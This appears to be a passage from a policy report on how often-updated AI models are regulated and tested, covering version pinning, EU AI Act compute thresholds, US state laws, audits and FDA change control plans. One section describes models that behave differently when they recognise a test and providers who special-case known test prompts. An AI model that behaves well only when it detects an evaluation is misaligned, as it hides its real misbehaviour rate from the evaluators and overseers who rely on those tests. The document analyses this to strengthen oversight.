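API customers can avoid many unexpected changes by requesting a specific dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI still offered both. General names are less reliable. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

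Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Names with dates or version numbers | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of versions that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the version behind each general name | 2 of 9 |
| A way to check that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

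Six of the nine companies also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage independent tests. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

Pinning may not keep everything else fixed. OpenAI's API returns a code called a system fingerprint, meant to help customers notice changes in the service. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of these codes over two months and concluded that none of the six model names they studied, including dated versions, was stable enough to identify one fixed system. But a new code can result from a change of software or hardware, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the weights. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's endpoints hourly and found no significant changes, though they covered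 a different selection of models.

### When the test gets special treatment

All these methods assume that a tester gets the same service as everyone else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler possibility, in which a company trains a new version to reproduce the old answers to prompts that testers are likely to use.

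The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Cursor's Federico Cassano reported such behaviour in simulated training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20% of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If an update raises that share to 70%, the measured rate will fall to 3%, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

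## When the rules treat an updated model as a new one

When a company updates its chatbot's weights, it has to decide whether the new checkpoint needs a fresh safety assessment. Repeating every test for every small update would be slow and expensive, but a company that relies on last year's results could miss a serious change. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have written rules about this, but the rules leave much of the judgement to developers.

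### The same model for life

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the big chatbots. The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In its view, a model's life begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is further development of the same model, even if the company retrains it every night for years. The law firm Orrick, which compares the draft and final texts in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), stresses that such work never creates a new model.

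Throughout the model's life, the company must also keep the technical documentation up to date and, if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the advanced capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when these fail.

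A company can also acquire new duties without changing any weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for ordinary use that somebody repurposes for a high-risk area.

### One third of the original compute

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

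We can try the test on one of the Commission's own examples, an unnamed language model with 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per weight per token:

original training = 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.66 × 10²³ operations

The limit is a third of this, or about 5.5 × 10²² operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which is 3 million tokens:

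fine-tuning = 6 × 1.54 billion × 3 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

The company could do this two million times before reaching the limit. The number of weights cancels out, so the figure would be the same for a larger model trained on the same amount of text. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

Reinforcement learning uses more computing but still falls far below the limit. Training on the sail problem for 1.9 million attempts doubled the mathematics score of a model of about this size. If each attempt was 1,000 tokens long, the training steps took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a 3,000th of the limit. Including the computing used to write the answers would raise this to about a 2,400th.

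The Commission reasonably expects a modification that exceeds the compute limit to change a model significantly, but a much smaller modification can do so too. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities and that few modifications currently exceed the limit. It also allows for case-by-case assessment.

One argument for the limit is that many small companies fine-tune models for narrow jobs, and a strict rule would burden all of them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model should become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, they usually have to document only the modification. But if they modify a model with systemic risk and exceed the limit, they must notify the Commission and assess the risks themselves.

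Cursor built Composer on another company's model, and a new checkpoint every five hours would mean up to 1,752 versions a year. The guidelines give no rule for adding up a long series of modifications. If each update counts separately, it is unlikely to come near a third of the original computing. If they are added together, a year's updates would reach that limit once each used 1/5,256 of the original computing, or about 3.4 billion tokens for a model originally trained on 18 trillion. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update but hasn't said how many it trains on, so the method of counting could decide whether it reaches the limit.

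### When a safety report needs updating

A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

The company must update this report if it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. Such reasons can include new tools, more computing for each answer, or further training that materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

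These rules can apply to a very small training run, because they depend on what changed in the model rather than how much computing the change took. But the company has to notice the change. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask for lighter tests at points the company chooses, such as particular dates or stages of development, followed by a fuller assessment if the results are worrying.

OpenAI released its April 2025 update before the code came out, and had no test for flattery at the time. Even if OpenAI had measured the flattery, the code would have required a new report only if the flattery undermined the company's case that systemic risks were acceptable.

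### "Substantially modified" in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An update that made a chatbot flatter people or reveal email addresses would normally fall well short of that.

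New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same wording. The governor signed it in December 2025, and later signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Pozza, Scott and White, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and conflicts with the Trump administration's wish to have one federal law instead of many state laws.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about 600 times as many as the Commission's example model. Companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the law. California uses the same threshold, but the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in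 future and may require further legislation.

Neither state gives a numerical test for "substantially modified". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". California has the same requirement. This avoids a fixed number that might soon be outdated, but lets each company choose its own threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says a state office can write detailed rules under the Act, so New York could eventually set a common threshold.

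The Illinois legislature followed by passing SB 315 in May 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the bill as enacted. SB 315 also requires a report for a substantially modified model. Under the bill, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

### What an annual audit can certify

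Suppose a developer covered by the Illinois law updated its chatbot every five hours. An auditor who tested one checkpoint would have tested the model that users had for 0.06% of the year. The auditor couldn't certify all of the year's 1,752 versions but could certify the developer's procedures, which is the approach Illinois law takes. According to Skadden, the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls.

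The auditor could, for example, check whether each release went through the required tests and whether anyone overruled a bad result. If the developer skipped the tests for 88 of the 1,752 releases, a random sample of 50 releases has about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 88. If it skipped them for only ten, the chance is about 25%. Software could check the records of every release, if the developer kept complete and honest ones.

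An auditor should also ask which earlier version the developer compares each update with. Suppose every update reduces the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses by 0.01 percentage points. No update looks substantial compared with the version before it, but after a year and about 1,750 updates, the share has fallen by 17.5 points. The developer could catch this decline by comparing each checkpoint with the last one it fully assessed.

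### When companies choose to retest

The big developers had rules for retesting models before these laws existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies typically called for tests during training and both before and after release. According to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute (computing adjusted for better methods) doubled. Anthropic's first policy required tests after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. Both also called for tests about every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

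A small fine-tuning run would never trigger a test that is required only when the amount of computing doubles. A test every three months would catch some of the run's effects, but with a new release every five hours, about 438 versions would reach users between tests.

Later versions rely more on judgement about capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reached an "alert threshold" in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, this led to a response plan that senior safety bodies reviewed. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from methods such as fine-tuning. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one based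 on public risk reports.

These rules mainly address dangerous capabilities, so an update that makes a model more deceptive but not more capable might not trigger them. However, the EU code also covers changes in a model's tendencies.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators that applies to models covered by California's law or the EU's rules on systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

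### Making the case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before each frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including fine-tuning.

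If a developer had to make this case before training, it would not need to decide afterwards whether the result was a new model. The requirement would also protect against harm during training, when an agent might attack a computer outside its test environment.

But nobody can test a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. The developer can test the starting checkpoint, inspect the reward for ways to cheat, and show that the agent can't reach the internet. It can also commit to stopping the run if monitoring finds certain behaviour. Arguing in advance that the finished model will behave well is much harder, because even the best system described earlier for forecasting side effects would probably give more false warnings than true ones. The developer would therefore need a second assessment before releasing the model.

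### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to handle frequent updates. It regulates medical devices, some of which use AI, for example to find signs of disease in scans. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes in its original application. The FDA published its final guidance on these change control plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025.

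In *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione reports that a plan has three parts: the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Suppose a device detects 90% of tumours in X-rays, and its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require a test on 1,000 new X-rays that contain confirmed tumours, with the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate starting at 88% or higher. If the retrained device still detects 90% of them, the interval is about 88.1% to 91.9%, so it passes. With only 200 X-rays, the interval would be about 85.8% to 94.2%, and the same device would fail. The plan could also set limits on false alarms and on performance for different groups of patients.

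The manufacturer and the FDA agree on what may change and what would count as failure before anyone sees the results, so the manufacturer can't release an update that fails just because users like it. An auditor can check each release against the plan without judging whether the change was "substantial".

### Could a chatbot have such a plan?

A plan like this could work well for a narrow product such as Cursor's Tab. A company could also use one for a single type of update to a general chatbot. The plan might permit training on recent news, limit how much the model's answers may differ from those of the last approved checkpoint, and require fixed scores for accuracy, privacy and resistance to misuse.

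A plan for all updates to a general chatbot would be much harder to write. Doctors can often confirm whether an X-ray shows a tumour, but a chatbot answers questions about medicine, law, relationships and almost everything else, and there is often no agreed right answer. Nobody can list every way it might go wrong. If the plan had consisted of OpenAI's release tests from April 2025, the update that flattered people would have passed.

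Frequent updates would also make the tests less reliable. A developer that checks 1,752 checkpoints a year against the same questions will gradually favour those that happen to do well on them, even if nobody trains on the questions. Suppose also that testing a checkpoint has a 5% chance of missing a harmful change. If 100 of the year's checkpoints contain such a change, about five will reach users. The plan would need new questions, monitoring after release, and a previous checkpoint ready to restore.

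Such a plan also requires a regulator that can reject it. The FDA can reject a manufacturer's plan, but neither the EU nor the three American states require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general chatbot. The nearest equivalent is the EU code, which requires a company to describe and justify in advance the points at which it will run its lighter tests. The AI Office receives this description, but the company doesn't need its approval before releasing an update.
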